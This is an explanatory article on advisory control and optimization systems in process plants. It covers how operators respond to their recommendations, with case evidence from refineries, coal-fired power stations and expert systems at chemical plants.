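# Advisory Control Systems in Process Plants and How Operators Respond to Their Recommendations

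## What an advisory system does and where the operator comes in

An advisory control system is software that calculates better settings for a running industrial plant and shows them to the plant's operator, who decides whether to apply them. Engineers call this arrangement open loop, because the calculated settings reach the plant only through a person. Refineries, chemical works and cement plants use such systems, mostly to save energy or get more product from the same feed. The operator sits in a control room, looks after one or more process units for a whole shift, and can change most of their settings.

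### The layers of control, on one column

A distillation column can separate methanol from water. Skogestad's *Distillation control* gives the limits for such a column as at most 0.5% water in the methanol and at most 0.1% methanol in the water. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom. The vapour becomes richer in methanol as it rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid returns to the column as reflux and the rest leaves as product. More steam gives a cleaner separation but a larger energy bill, and too much floods the column because the rising vapour holds back the falling liquid.

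The lowest layer consists of instruments and valves. The basic controllers sit above it, and each compares one measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and adjusts one flow. *Exercise 2*, a student problem from the University of Edinburgh, gives a complete scheme for a column like this. One controller holds the feed flow. Another controls a temperature in the upper half of the column by adjusting the rate at which product leaves the top, and an analyser corrects the target for that temperature. A third holds the bottom temperature by adjusting the steam valve, and two more keep the liquid levels steady. The scheme uses temperature as a stand-in for purity because the temperature on a well-chosen tray shifts with the composition of the liquid, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo.

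These controllers disturb one another. Extra steam meant for the bottom also sends more vapour to the top. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with this by using a dynamic model of the column to move several variables together while respecting limits, typically every minute or so. In its standard form it minimizes a sum, over the coming time steps, of

Q × (measurement − setpoint)² + R × (size of move)²

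where the weights Q and R set the balance between accuracy and calm. No price appears in that expression. Prices enter one layer up, in real-time optimization (RTO), which recalculates the most profitable feasible operating point every few hours. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes its cost function as

J = (feed price × feed) + (energy price × energy) − (product price × product)

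and the setpoints that minimize J become the targets for the layer below. Production planning sits at the top and decides what the site should make, from which feed. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, divides the hierarchy a little differently, into field devices, regulatory control, advanced control and production control.

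Many plants lack some of these layers. According to Skogestad, industry usually has no optimization layer, so people do the economic optimization by hand, if anyone does it, or engineers build it into the controllers. NTNU's *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides on the same hierarchy, describes RTO as rarely used and manual control as still common, and puts "Operator/RTO" in a single box. So when a plant adds an advisory system, someone has usually been choosing the column's setpoints already, by habit and experience, and now also sees the system's recommendations.

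### The path of one recommendation

Suppose the column is making water with 0.02% methanol in it, five times cleaner than the limit requires, and the operator holds a tray in the lower half at 92 °C. Steam has just become more expensive. The optimizer is about to recommend 90 °C, which would save steam and let slightly more methanol escape with the water. (The temperatures and the 0.02% are invented for illustration.)

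The run starts with a data check. The flow into the column must equal the flow out, so if the meters show 100 tonnes an hour going in and 97 coming out, at least one of them is wrong. Data reconciliation adjusts all the readings slightly until they balance. This works for random noise, but a broken meter produces a gross error, which Naysmith and Douglas (1995), in *Review of Real Time Optimization in the Chemical Process Industries*, point out spreads small false corrections across the other measurements. The software therefore has to find and remove that error first. A missing signal can also stop the run. They advise estimating the missing value or switching off only the part of the optimizer that depends on it, because an optimizer that stops for every failed instrument will hardly ever run in a large plant.

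The system next tests whether the column is at steady state. Most optimizers use a steady-state model, which data from a column that is still settling will corrupt. Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, examined two commercial systems running on crude oil distillation units in Brazil. One system divides the variance of successive differences in a signal by the signal's total variance. The ratio is near 2 for pure noise around a constant level and near zero for a drifting signal, and the signal passes if the ratio exceeds a critical value. The vendor had added a tolerance, chosen by the user, that sets a minimum value for the numerator. On 23 days of data from eight signals, the original test classed each signal as steady between 0% and 6.8% of the time. With the tolerances, the range was 81.1% to 99.5%. Loosening the test keeps the operator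 from going days without advice, but it also produces advice based on data from a column that is still settling.

If the data pass, the software updates the model by adjusting unmeasured quantities, such as tray efficiency, until its predictions match the plant. This step often fails. In 1,000 runs of one of the Brazilian systems over three months, the update converged 59.7% of the time. Even when it converged, estimates of the feed's properties often jumped by as much as 20% between consecutive runs, roughly an hour and a half apart, although the crude oil changed about once a week. Recommendations based on such estimates may change for no reason an operator could find in the plant.

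The optimization searches for the lowest-cost setpoints within all the limits. Engineers usually also cap the size of each move. Naysmith and Douglas describe a project on a refinery fractionation plant whose engineers suggested allowing only as much change as the plant could make in one to three hours, so the recommendation on the screen may be only one step toward the optimum. The solver can also fail to find a solution, or find the optimum of an inaccurate model. In a textbook reactor example in Pannocchia's *Steady-state Real-Time Optimization*, applying the model's optimum earns 151.3, which is 22% less than the 193.2 the true optimum would earn.

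The operator sees nothing until this point. A useful display shows the current value, the recommended value, the expected saving and the limit that prevents a larger move. Our column needs one or two numbers, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining* describes a typical refinery application with 25 outputs. Naysmith and Douglas warn that operators will turn the optimizer off "at the first excuse" if the reason for a change is obscure. An operator can also leave a recommendation unread because it arrived during an alarm.

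The operator then has to judge the recommendation. The operator may know that a different feed tank comes on line in an hour, or that the analyser has been reading low since the morning. In *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, Galan, De Prada and colleagues (2021) list factors that operators weigh but a real-time optimisation (RTO) model normally leaves out, including people, safety, equipment availability and catalyst condition.

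An operator who agrees opens the temperature controller on the screen and types 90. If MPC is running the column, the operator changes its target or limits instead. The change can still go wrong if the basic controller is in manual, the operator types 91 to be careful, or the next shift puts 92 back.

Sometimes a person has to translate the advice before entering it. Galan and colleagues describe a real-time optimization (RTO) system at the Petronor refinery in Spain that covers the hydrogen network linking 18 plants and solves a problem with about 2,000 variables every two hours. The system does not send its results directly to the model predictive controller (MPC) as setpoints, because the network is rarely steady and the results are soon out of date. Instead, engineers extract general policies from the solutions, such as sending less hydrogen from one header to another. Operators then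 pass these policies on to the MPC, which runs every minute, or engineers build them into the MPC's own small optimizer.

After the operator enters the new setpoint, the column takes time to respond. A simple process covers 63% of the distance to its new setpoint in one time constant and 98% in four, which is why Skogestad recommends that each control layer act at least four times, and preferably ten times, more slowly than the one below. The feed or the weather may change in the meantime, making it harder to see the effect of the new setpoint.

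The optimizer waits for the column to settle before it calculates again. On distillation units the minimum interval is typically 30 minutes to 2 hours, according to Câmara and colleagues. They also compared the profit predicted by each run with the profit calculated at the start of the next. The median predicted gain was only 0.01%, and the median result was lower than predicted. Both figures come from the optimizer's own model, so they are weak evidence about actual profit, but they suggest that many of the moves were responses to noise. If the operator left the setpoint at 92 °C, the next run will probably recommend 90 °C again, and a log that doesn't group repeated recommendations will count one refusal several times.

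### Who writes the setpoint

The same calculation can run in four modes.

| Mode | Does the operator see the advice? | Who enters the setpoint? | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No; the system only logs it | The operator, unaided | The column stays at 92 °C |
| Advisory mode | Yes | The operator, by hand | The column stays at 92 °C |
| Operator approval with automatic entry | Yes | The software, once the operator accepts | The column stays at 92 °C |
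| Closed loop | It depends on the display | The software | The column moves to 90 °C |

Automatic entry after approval spares the operator from typing in the change, which prevents many errors and partial moves, but a single "accept" button also makes it easier to agree without looking. If the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval leaves the setpoint unchanged, while a closed-loop system applies its recommendation. Operators still have some power in closed loop because the optimizer takes its upper and lower limits from the control system, where operations staff set them. An operator can refuse the advice by narrowing the allowed range around 92 °C, without switching anything off.

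The term "advisory" has more than one meaning. The engineer Umesh Mathur, interviewed in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, calls any RTO system open-loop or advisory if it has no connection to an underlying MPC layer. His definition is based on that connection, whereas the table classifies systems by who applies the setting. Naming the layer also helps, since at Petronor the RTO is largely advisory while the MPC beneath it runs in closed loop.

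### Three families of advisor

RTO derives its advice from a physical model and prices. A rule-based expert system instead uses if-then rules that engineers have collected from experienced operators and from trials. For example, a rule might say to cut the steam by 2% if the pressure drop across the trays climbs while the steam flow is constant. An operator can read such a rule and dispute it, but the rules cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of.

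Some machine-learning recommenders learn a model of the plant from its history and then optimize over that model. Others learn a policy directly by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how a learned component can supply the setpoints in place of RTO. Nobody then has to write out the chemistry. But according to Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a purely data-driven model may not hold far beyond the conditions it was trained on. They also found few tests of trial-and-error learning on physical equipment, and most of those involved small systems or the tuning of basic controllers.

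A model that fits past data well can still give bad advice. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a vinyl acetate plant with a single best operating point and trained two models on its data. One combined known physics with a neural network for the reaction rates, and the other was purely data-driven. Both reproduced the measurements accurately, but in the worst cases, running the plant at the part-physical model's optimum lost close to 30% of the achievable profit, and running it at the data-driven model's optimum lost over 50%. An operator would have been right to reject those recommendations despite the models' accurate fit.

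The newest recommenders are language models. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposed purity setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, each with a written rationale. In the gated version, a second simulation ran 30 minutes ahead and blocked any proposal that broke a limit. No human operator took part, so the experiment tested the quality of the proposals but not how operators would respond to them.

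### What the operator answers for

The optimizer maximizes profit, as defined by its cost function, within the limits people set. The function normally covers feed, product and energy but leaves out fixed costs such as labour. People must supply the safety limits, quality requirements and prices. Naysmith and Douglas reproduce a list of things optimizers will not do, which includes supplying all three. If someone enters an outdated steam price, the optimizer will still run and use that price.

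The operator is responsible for safety, for keeping the product within specification, for protecting equipment, and for a quiet shift with few alarms and no unfinished work for the next crew. These goals are often compatible with profit, but they conflict with it near the plant's limits, where optimizers tend to operate. For a valuable product such as methanol, the NTNU slides treat the purity limit as always the best place to run, because purifying further wastes energy and leaves the plant with less product to sell. The optimum is then exactly 0.5% water, and even the smallest disturbance can put the product off specification. Controllers need a safety margin, which Skogestad calls a backoff, wherever they must not cross a limit even briefly.

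An operator who holds the methanol at 0.3% water is applying their own backoff. It may be too large, or it may allow for a disturbance that the model lacks, and nobody can tell which from the refusal alone. Either way, operators have an incentive to be cautious, because an off-specification tank can be traced to a particular time and person, while steam saved over a month usually can't.

### Following, ignoring and trusting

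An operator *follows* a recommendation when the plant's setting comes to match it within a stated tolerance and time. An operator *ignores* a recommendation when the system displays it and the setting does not move towards it in that time, whether the operator rejected the advice or never looked at it. *Selective adoption* means following only some of the advice, such as certain recommendations, variables or directions, or part of a move. On the column, that might mean going to 91 °C when the system recommends 90 °C, or accepting every move towards purer product but none towards the limit.

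These words describe settings. A setting that matches the advice does not prove that the advice caused it, because the operator might have made the same change unprompted. Two other terms describe the operator's state of mind. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's reliability, so that the operator follows good advice and rejects bad advice. *Habituation* is a routine of accepting or ignoring advice that no longer depends on how good the advice is.

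## Deciding whether to start in advisory mode: the record of plant optimizers

A plant that buys an optimizer can keep it in advisory mode permanently, use advisory mode for a few weeks before closing the loop, or close the loop as soon as the software works. Umesh Mathur, the engineer who defines advisory RTO as RTO without an MPC layer, told Control Global that open-loop (advisory) applications "hardly ever" bring sustained economic benefits.

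That is a practitioner's view, and Mathur gives no count of plants to support it. His definition also makes the claim hard to test. In a system without an MPC layer, people must enter the setpoints, and nothing coordinates the basic controllers while the plant moves. Either could cause the savings to fade. He says closed-loop systems typically stay on line at least 99% of the time, and he cites paybacks ranging from under a month to two years. But he also says success requires permanent, trained staff, and a plant with such staff might have done well with an advisory system too.

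### Refineries and petrochemical plants

The first optimizers failed for technical and staffing reasons that had little to do with operators. *Managing Process Plants for Failure* (Lydon, 2011) reports a talk by Charles Cutler, a control engineer who spent 23 years at Shell. Cutler said that the enthusiasm of the mid-1960s gave way to frustration in the 1970s because computers were slow and unreliable, the software was hard to program and the modelling tools were inadequate. Salespeople had also played down how many experienced engineers a plant would need once the system was running.

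By the early 1990s, some optimizers were paying off. Naysmith and Douglas describe one at an olefins plant, in service from February 1991, that solved about 31,000 equations in each 20-minute cycle. It paid for itself in under a year and increased the value added by the process by 5% to 10%. Another optimizer, at a refinery's power plant, ran every half hour and updated the plant about 20 times a day. It saved 3% of the fuel, or about $2.1 million a year, according to an audit. But Naysmith and Douglas mention many other systems that started well and then fell into disuse because the owners assigned too few trained people to maintain them.

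A 2011 review of industrial practice by Darby and colleagues found the same problem. *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022) draws on that review in stating that industry uses RTO less than its economic promise would suggest, and that companies often switch it off for lack of skilled staff. Darby and colleagues also considered the wait for steady state a fundamental limit. Both problems affect advisory and closed-loop systems, since a model that nobody maintains will produce bad setpoints whether an operator or the control system enters them.

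Closing the loop doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The two Brazilian refinery systems that Câmara and colleagues examined passed their setpoints to the advanced control system, which applied them. But the predicted gains were negligible, so an operator who ignored most of the recommendations would have lost very little. Câmara and colleagues warned that the changes could even lower profit.

None of this refutes Mathur. A proper test would compare similar plants over years, some with advisory RTO and some with closed-loop RTO, all with an MPC layer and comparable staff. The reviews contain no such comparison. They suggest that poor maintenance and weak models can ruin an optimizer in either mode, so a failed advisory project is weak evidence against advisory mode.

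An optimizer can also be useful without running on line. An undated Oil & Gas Journal article, which counts about 100 large refinery RTO applications compared with 5,000 of advanced control, notes that refiners often use RTO models for off-line studies, such as finding a bottleneck or working out the effect of a new feed or catalyst. The benefits of these studies can easily exceed those of on-line use. Judging an advisory system only by the setpoints operators enter leaves out these benefits.

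### A few weeks of advice before closing the loop

*Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process* (Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) describes advisory mode as a short stage in commissioning. The team works for the plastics producer Borouge International, formerly Borealis, which installed RTO at a polypropylene plant in 2023 and at a polyethylene plant in 2025, and planned a third installation for 2026. The reactors and the recovery section already had MPC, which could carry out the optimizer's setpoints.

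At the 2023 plant, engineers first ran offline simulations and trained the operators. The optimizer then spent several weeks in advisory mode while engineers checked its targets, before it began writing setpoints directly to the MPC layer. It still returns to calculating setpoints without applying them whenever the plant leaves steady state, and operators can open the loop at any time.

Operators at the polyethylene plant had traditionally run one reactor conservatively. The optimizer found settings that used less catalyst for the same output and quality, and operators have since adopted targets close to these as their baseline. As a result, the plant runs nearer its economic optimum even when the loop is open. This is some evidence that advice can remain useful after the software stops applying it.

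Kaufmann and colleagues still recommend closed-loop control for the full benefit, because catalyst activity and other disturbances can change the best settings from day to day, and operators who have learned a better baseline may not track those changes. The account comes from the team that built the system. They withhold the size of the savings for commercial reasons and don't report how often operators followed the recommendations. They say the advisory period builds operators' confidence, which is plausible, but they report no measurement of it.

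### The power-station survey

Many more optimizers have been installed in coal-fired power stations. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required many of these stations to emit less nitrogen oxide (NOx) but left them some choice of method. Software that found better settings for air, fuel and burners looked cheap compared with new equipment, and deregulation gave utilities another reason to save fuel.

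*Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is the main evidence on what became of this software. Suppliers and utilities had reported optimizers on roughly 280 to 300 coal-fired units. The investigator contacted 15 utilities, which together had about 100 units with optimizers, and estimated from their answers that 100 to 130 coal units across the industry were still using the software. These were 35% to 45% of the units that had installed it, and all of them ran it in closed loop.

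EPRI also broke the picture down by product:

| Software | Reported installations | Still in use in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramax | About 65 | None |
| GNOCIS | About 20 | One |
| Pavilion | No total given | About half |
| NeuCo and Pegasus | More than 100 for NeuCo and about 70 in US power plants for Pegasus | 50% to 70% of plants |
| Emerson | 108 worldwide, many for steam temperature alone | No estimate |

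These numbers are rough. The 15 utilities had all put optimizers in several plants, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the software than the average utility, and the true survival rate may have been lower. Many contacts also wanted their names and experience kept confidential. The statement that every surviving system ran in closed loop may be slightly overstated, since EPRI elsewhere describes only "most" Pegasus applications as closed-loop.

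Utilities gave several reasons for no longer using their optimizers. Some had bought one to avoid fitting low-NOx burners, but later regulations required the burners anyway, and often catalytic equipment to remove NOx from the flue gas. The new equipment made the optimizer's model inaccurate, as could a large change in coal quality. Utilities usually had to pay the supplier to recalibrate the model, and some decided this wasn't worth the money.

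Other systems stopped when the "plant champion" moved elsewhere. This is EPRI's term for the person, usually a performance engineer, who can adjust and troubleshoot the software and help colleagues use it. Some old units lacked digital controls or enough instruments for the optimizer to work properly. Staff also doubted the benefits or feared for their jobs. EPRI doesn't say how many units stopped for each reason, so its survey doesn't show which reasons were most common.

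### Whether advisory mode caused the abandonment

The survey at first seems to be strong evidence against advisory mode. Ultramax never ran in closed loop, and none of its roughly 65 installations was still in use, while every optimizer still in use ran in closed loop. EPRI partly blames the lack of a closed loop, noting that Ultramax stopped working as soon as plant engineers stopped using it.

That remark is plausible because an advisory system stops having any effect once people lose interest in it, whereas a closed-loop system runs until somebody turns it off. This helps a closed-loop system survive a busy month or a change of staff, but a neglected one can also keep applying poor setpoints. EPRI counted systems in use, whether or not they still saved money.

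The clearly advisory installations all came from one supplier, the maker of Ultramax, which Pegasus bought. Pegasus then started no new power-station projects with the software, so its users had good reason to expect little further support. Pavilion's users faced a similar problem after that company left the utility market and Pegasus acquired the rights to its technology. EPRI expected the remaining Pavilion users to upgrade or stop using the software soon. Pegasus itself changed hands after the survey. By October 2008 it was a division of NeuCo, according to the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Mercury Specie and Multi-pollutant control project* (2008), and GE later bought NeuCo.

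Closed-loop suppliers lost many users as well. If all 65 Ultramax installations were on coal units, removing them leaves about 215 to 235 units, of which 100 to 130 (roughly 43% to 60%) were still using an optimizer. EPRI doesn't record which mode the systems no longer in use had run in, but some had almost certainly run in closed loop. The utility Cinergy, for example, installed Pegasus software on nearly all its units above 160 MW, and its operators later turned the software off on a number of them.

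Either sort of project could end when its champion left. Three plants owned by the power company Dynegy gave up Ultramax when the person responsible for it left. A successful GNOCIS project at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Kingston Unit 9 ended for the same reason, and the utility changed its plans to extend it to other units.

Advisory mode probably made Ultramax easier to abandon. The survey can't show how much easier, because it effectively compares one defunct product with several that still had suppliers. Comparing the same software in both modes would be far more useful.

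Pegasus's NeuSIGHT comes closest. It used a neural network, a model that learns relationships from plant data, and retrained it online as coal and equipment changed. *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*, a 1998 conference paper from Pegasus, describes advisory installations on units from 146 to 800 MW, and several sites in closed loop. By 2005 most Pegasus applications were closed-loop. So a product with many advisory installations could last, but the published figures don't show how many sites switched between advisory and closed-loop operation, or how survival compared between the two.

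Pegasus claimed reductions of up to 60% in NOx and up to 2% overall in heat rate, the fuel energy used per unit of electricity. EPRI's range for NOx was 5% to 35%, so the vendor's best case is a poor basis for planning. NS Energy reported that the Labadie station in Missouri, one of the better-known users, cut NOx by over 30% with 24 adjustable settings, in addition to the reduction from new burner equipment. EPRI counted Labadie's four units among the most successful projects in 2005. The station had three engineers dedicated to improving performance, and their work included the optimizer. This may explain its success better than the choice of mode does.

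### Hennepin Unit 2

An Ultramax project at Hennepin Unit 2, Illinois Power's 235 MW coal-fired boiler, is the best counterexample to the view that advisory systems simply fail. The company had three boilers to deal with under the first phase of the NOx rules. It fitted low-NOx burners to two and decided to tune the third, Hennepin, which saved $9.4 million in capital work according to *Illinois power's operator advisory system to reduce heat rate and control NOx* (1995). The paper came from the utility, EPRI and Ultramax's service business, all of which had an interest in a good result.

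Ultramax used a method called sequential process optimization. During normal operation, the software guided the operator through a series of adjustments, using the results of earlier ones to choose better settings. The project's goals of reducing NOx and raising efficiency had equal weight. After less than two weeks of effort, NOx at full load fell by more than 20%, and boiler efficiency rose from 89.3% to 91.5%. For the same steam output, that efficiency gain would cut fuel use by about 2.4%.

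However, the boiler had not been tuned beforehand. EPRI found that well-tuned units usually achieved NOx reductions of 5% to 20%, and that reductions above 25% often reflected poor earlier tuning. It reported heat-rate improvements of at most 0.5% at full load. Hennepin's efficiency gain was nearly five times as large, so much of it may have come from correcting settings that a good boiler engineer could have fixed without the software. The gain was still worth having, but a second campaign would probably yield much less.

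This gain also came before the continuous advisory system existed, during a concentrated two-week exercise in which people expected to make changes and measure the results. The team connected its models to the unit's control system to advise operators continuously only afterwards, a step that *Illinois Power's on-line Operator Advisory System to control NOx* discusses. The result is therefore stronger evidence for guided tuning than for permanent advice. It is unclear how often operators followed the later recommendations and how much of the original gain lasted.

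Illinois Power was satisfied enough to plan similar systems for all its fossil-fuel units, at five plants, by late 1998. *Illinois Power's online dynamic optimization of cyclone boilers* (1998) covers the company's work on cyclone boilers, which have fewer settings to adjust. By 2005 Hennepin was a Dynegy plant. Dynegy had used Ultramax at four plants, but three stopped using it when the people who championed it left. EPRI doesn't name those three, so it is unclear whether Hennepin was one of them.

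After Ultramax, Hennepin's Unit 2 moved to a closed-loop product from another supplier, about nine years after its guided tuning. This was an Emerson optimizer, received in 2004, from a product line that sends its adjustments directly to the control system. Unit 1 had Pegasus software. The plant originally had two engineers on site and another at headquarters to support the optimizers. The early success with Ultramax may have encouraged the investment in the Emerson product, but Dynegy was also choosing optimizers plant by plant.

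### When to start in advisory mode

Advisory mode makes the most sense when the best settings change slowly. At Hennepin, two weeks of guided changes were enough to find a much better operating point, and at Borouge, operators could adopt a new baseline and keep much of its advantage. A plant with a few badly chosen setpoints may get most of the available benefit from a short campaign. It should then budget for that campaign and a later check, since a permanent advisory system would have little left to recommend.

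An advisory start also suits a plant whose model is untested and whose operators know about constraints the model lacks. Shadow mode is enough if engineers only want to compare the calculated settings with what the plant did. Operators who see the advice can also object to it, but their objections are useful only if someone records them and corrects the model. Otherwise operators will keep seeing the same mistakes, and the trial may damage the reputation of a system that could have worked.

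A plant that starts in advisory mode should have a way to move to closed loop. Borouge already had MPC, trained its operators beforehand and kept the advisory stage to several weeks. Turner and Mayes (2005), in *Advanced Optimisation*, describe a 500 MW unit at Plant Hammond in Georgia where an overall optimizer coordinated several smaller ones. It ran in open loop, and they thought it would probably never run in closed loop, partly because the design relied on Excel and placed the models too far from the control system. If the business case needs continuous savings, engineers should establish before the trial that they can close the loop, even if they don't intend to do so soon.

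An optimizer that gives frequent advice on many variables is poorly suited to a long advisory period. A refinery optimizer with 25 outputs that runs every two hours could ask for up to 300 changes a day. Operators won't enter all of those by hand, and the changes they do enter may not be worthwhile without the ones they skip. If the optimum depends on disturbances that change from hour to hour, it is better to check the model in shadow mode, keep the advisory stage brief, and then close the loop within tight limits.

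Conflicting advice is another reason to wait. Turner and Mayes give the example of tilting burners. Lowering them generally reduces NOx and unburnt carbon but may also cool the steam and make the plant less efficient, so two separate optimizers could recommend opposite moves. The plant has to decide which goal comes first before it shows operators both recommendations. Turner and Mayes also note that UK power stations had been more concerned with reliability, availability and emissions than with small efficiency gains. Where managers hold that view, operators have little reason to pursue a 0.5% saving.

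Some plants shouldn't start in advisory or closed-loop mode yet. Either kind of system can fail if the instruments are poor, a planned equipment change will soon invalidate the model, or no engineer is available to maintain it. EPRI estimated that installing an optimizer would take three to four months of in-house work, followed by 10% to 20% of an engineer's time. An advisory system is unlikely to need less, because somebody also has to explain the recommendations and deal with the operators' replies.

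A plant that wants an advisory stage will probably have to ask for it. In EPRI's typical schedule, calibration ends in week 22, closed-loop operation begins in week 24, and acceptance testing and training follow in week 25. That leaves operators almost no time to work with the recommendations before the software starts applying them.

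## Choosing what to advise on: lessons from expert systems

The optimizers in the power-station survey all recommended settings. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemical companies and nuclear laboratories built rule-based expert systems, mostly to diagnose failures and advise operators how to respond. Moore (1986), in *Expert Systems in Process Control*, considered on-line advice to plant operators one of the most promising uses of the technology, because an operator in a modern control room had thousands of measurements to monitor. The record of these systems helps in deciding which of the operator's problems to advise on, which has to be settled before choosing software.

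### From sensor readings to advice

A rule-based aid consists of a store of rules and a separate program, the inference engine, that applies them. The software first turns sensor readings into facts, often by replacing numbers with words. *Expert System Trains, Advises Process Operators* (Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues, 1990) describes how this worked in OPAS, the Operator Advisor System, a prototype at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. For example, in the regenerator of a catalytic cracker, where carbon burns off the used catalyst, OPAS classes the oxygen, the carbon dioxide, the carbon left on the catalyst and the temperature as high, OK or low. The result is one of 60 possible patterns, such as "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi". OPAS looks up the pattern in a file of cases from experienced operators and engineers, and retrieves the advice stored with it.

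Other systems derive their advice in several steps. In forward chaining, the inference engine applies every rule whose conditions match the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it produces no new conclusions.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a valve sticks on a distillation column. Condensed vapour collects in a drum, from which 8 tonnes an hour return to the column as reflux and 5 leave as product. A controller keeps the drum level steady by adjusting the product valve. When the condensed vapour drops from 13 to 12 tonnes an hour, the controller signals the valve to close from 60% to 45%, which should cut the product flow to 4 tonnes an hour, but the valve doesn't move.

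The software now has three facts: the signal to the valve has fallen by 15 points, the product meter still reads 5 tonnes an hour, and the drum is losing 1 tonne an hour. It also has three rules:

1. If the signal to a valve changes by more than 10 points and the measured flow stays the same for a minute, either the valve is stuck or the flow meter is wrong.
2. If one of those is true, and the drum level is changing at the rate the measured flows imply, the meter is right and the valve is stuck.
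3. If the product valve is stuck and the drum is losing liquid, advise the operator to throttle the product with the hand valve and send someone to inspect the stuck one.

Rule 1 leaves two possible causes. For rule 2, the software calculates 12 − 8 − 5 = −1 tonne an hour, which matches the falling level. If the valve had closed and the meter had failed, the true product flow would be 4 and the level would be steady. So the valve must be stuck, and rule 3 gives the advice. The explanation is the list of rules and readings that led to this advice. An operator can check it in seconds by comparing the valve signal with the flow, or ask a colleague outside to look at the valve.

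Early diagnosis saves a lot of time here. Stanley (1992), in *Expert Systems in the Process Industries*, describes a similar fault in which the drum empties, the reflux stops, and the product goes off specification half an hour after the valve sticks. An on-line analyser detects the bad product within another ten minutes, and the laboratory confirms it in two hours. Software monitoring the valve could find the fault in less than a minute.

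### What chemical plants and paper mills learned

Greg Stanley worked for Gensym, which sold G2, a package for building expert systems. Most of the systems in his reviews used G2, so he had an interest in their success. But he also describes an earlier system that its owner abandoned.

FALCON, DuPont's first on-line expert system, diagnosed faults at a nylon plant in Victoria, Texas. *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems* (Stanley, 1991) reports that it had about 650 rules and 31 inputs. DuPont tested it against a simulation of at least 25 likely faults, such as failed pumps and fouled heat exchangers. During its first months at the plant, FALCON detected five of the six real faults of the types it covered. This is encouraging, but with so few faults, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. FALCON could diagnose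 only one failure at a time.

At first it also announced many faults that didn't exist. This is hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once a month and the software tests for it every minute, or about 43,000 times a month. If noise causes a false detection in 0.1% of the tests, the operator gets about 43 false alarms for every real one.

DuPont's engineers dealt with noise by having the software announce a fault only after detecting it repeatedly. This doesn't help with a temperature sensor that has drifted, because its error is much the same at every test. The engineers therefore had the software estimate the persistent error in each energy balance and correct for it, although this correction could also hide a real fault that develops slowly. They also had to add logic to recognize plant shutdowns, during which the normal rules made no sense.

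DuPont considered FALCON a technical success but stopped using it. Programmers had written it from scratch in the language LISP, and it cost too much to develop and to update as the plant changed. DuPont then built another system for the same plant in G2. The new system went on line in March 1990, helped control product quality, and displayed response plans that operators could follow. Stanley reports better quality and lower losses, but gives no figures for the plant.

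Monsanto chose a narrower task at its Krummrich chemical plant. Its software checked sensors, valves and control loops, which fail in much the same way everywhere, so engineers could reuse most of the rules. It covered 200 of the plant's 475 sensors and 100 of its 135 control loops. It could detect some faults that set off no immediate alarm, such as a frozen valve or a plugged tank vent. Monsanto's internal studies had found that operators often overlooked small problems like these until they caused major upsets. The company estimated that process interruptions cost $500,000 a year and that the system saved half of that.

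Expert systems could advise on settings too. At a Norwegian paper mill run by Norske Skog, a system called EPAK assessed paper quality and recommended changing one to three settings, subject to the operator's approval. It also simulated the effect of each change, and operators could use this feature to test their own ideas. Stanley says the simulation was very popular and did much to win operators' acceptance. EPAK often recommended a small change first and another only if quality improved, so operators could see whether the advice was working before going further.

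A system at a 3M waste incinerator advised operators how long to burn each drum of waste. The contents varied widely, so a fixed burning time had to be long enough for the worst drum. The software estimated how each drum would burn and predicted its emissions, which allowed shorter times for easier drums. 3M expected to put some settings under closed-loop control by the end of 1991. Other expert systems had no operator to advise. At the Reliable Water Company's remote, unattended desalination plants, the software could reset a tripped circuit breaker and restart the plant.

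The reviews don't show how long most of these systems lasted. The Krummrich system had been running for less than two years when Stanley described it. The clearest lesson is that plants gave up early custom-built systems because only specialists could change them. Stanley's employer sold the alternative and so had an interest in this explanation, but it fits what happened to many optimizers when nobody maintained their models.

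Interest in fault diagnosis did last. Process Engineering's *Send for an EXPERT* (2000) describes a consortium, including BP, Honeywell and Texaco, with $20 million to develop a system that would detect trouble before the alarms went off. The consortium aimed to cut preventable upsets by 90%, but the article reports no results. At the nuclear fuel company BNFL's Springfields site, software compared plant data with a database of past faults and gave the operator a list of possible matches, ranked by probability. If none was close, the operator could add the new fault and its remedy. A ranking like this makes it plain that the top diagnosis may be wrong, and DuPont's users had wanted one.

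OPAS was instead meant to teach inexperienced operators how veterans ran the plant. Chevron first built it for a train of distillation columns that separate light gases, because people already understood the process well. Touchstone and colleagues believed that advice is best given only on request, so operators had to ask for it. That suits training but would be useless for a stuck valve that nobody has noticed. The prototype was too slow to monitor the whole plant and Chevron hadn't formally commissioned it, so it provides no evidence on whether operators followed the advice or ran the plant better.

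Drawing on several years of installing small advisory systems in one plant, Zurcher separates the question of where to apply them from the barriers to acceptance and the prerequisites for success. The distinction is useful because an advisory system can fail even with well-trained operators if it advises them on something they already do well.

DuPont had a good way to find such mistakes. An operator who rejected a recommendation could enter the reason, and a local engineer periodically reviewed these comments and updated the rules. This gave operators some influence over the system and showed the engineer which rules needed work.

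### Experiments with reactor operators

Plant reports rarely include a comparison group. The nuclear industry had simulators, so it could compare operators who had an aid during a simulated accident with operators who did not.

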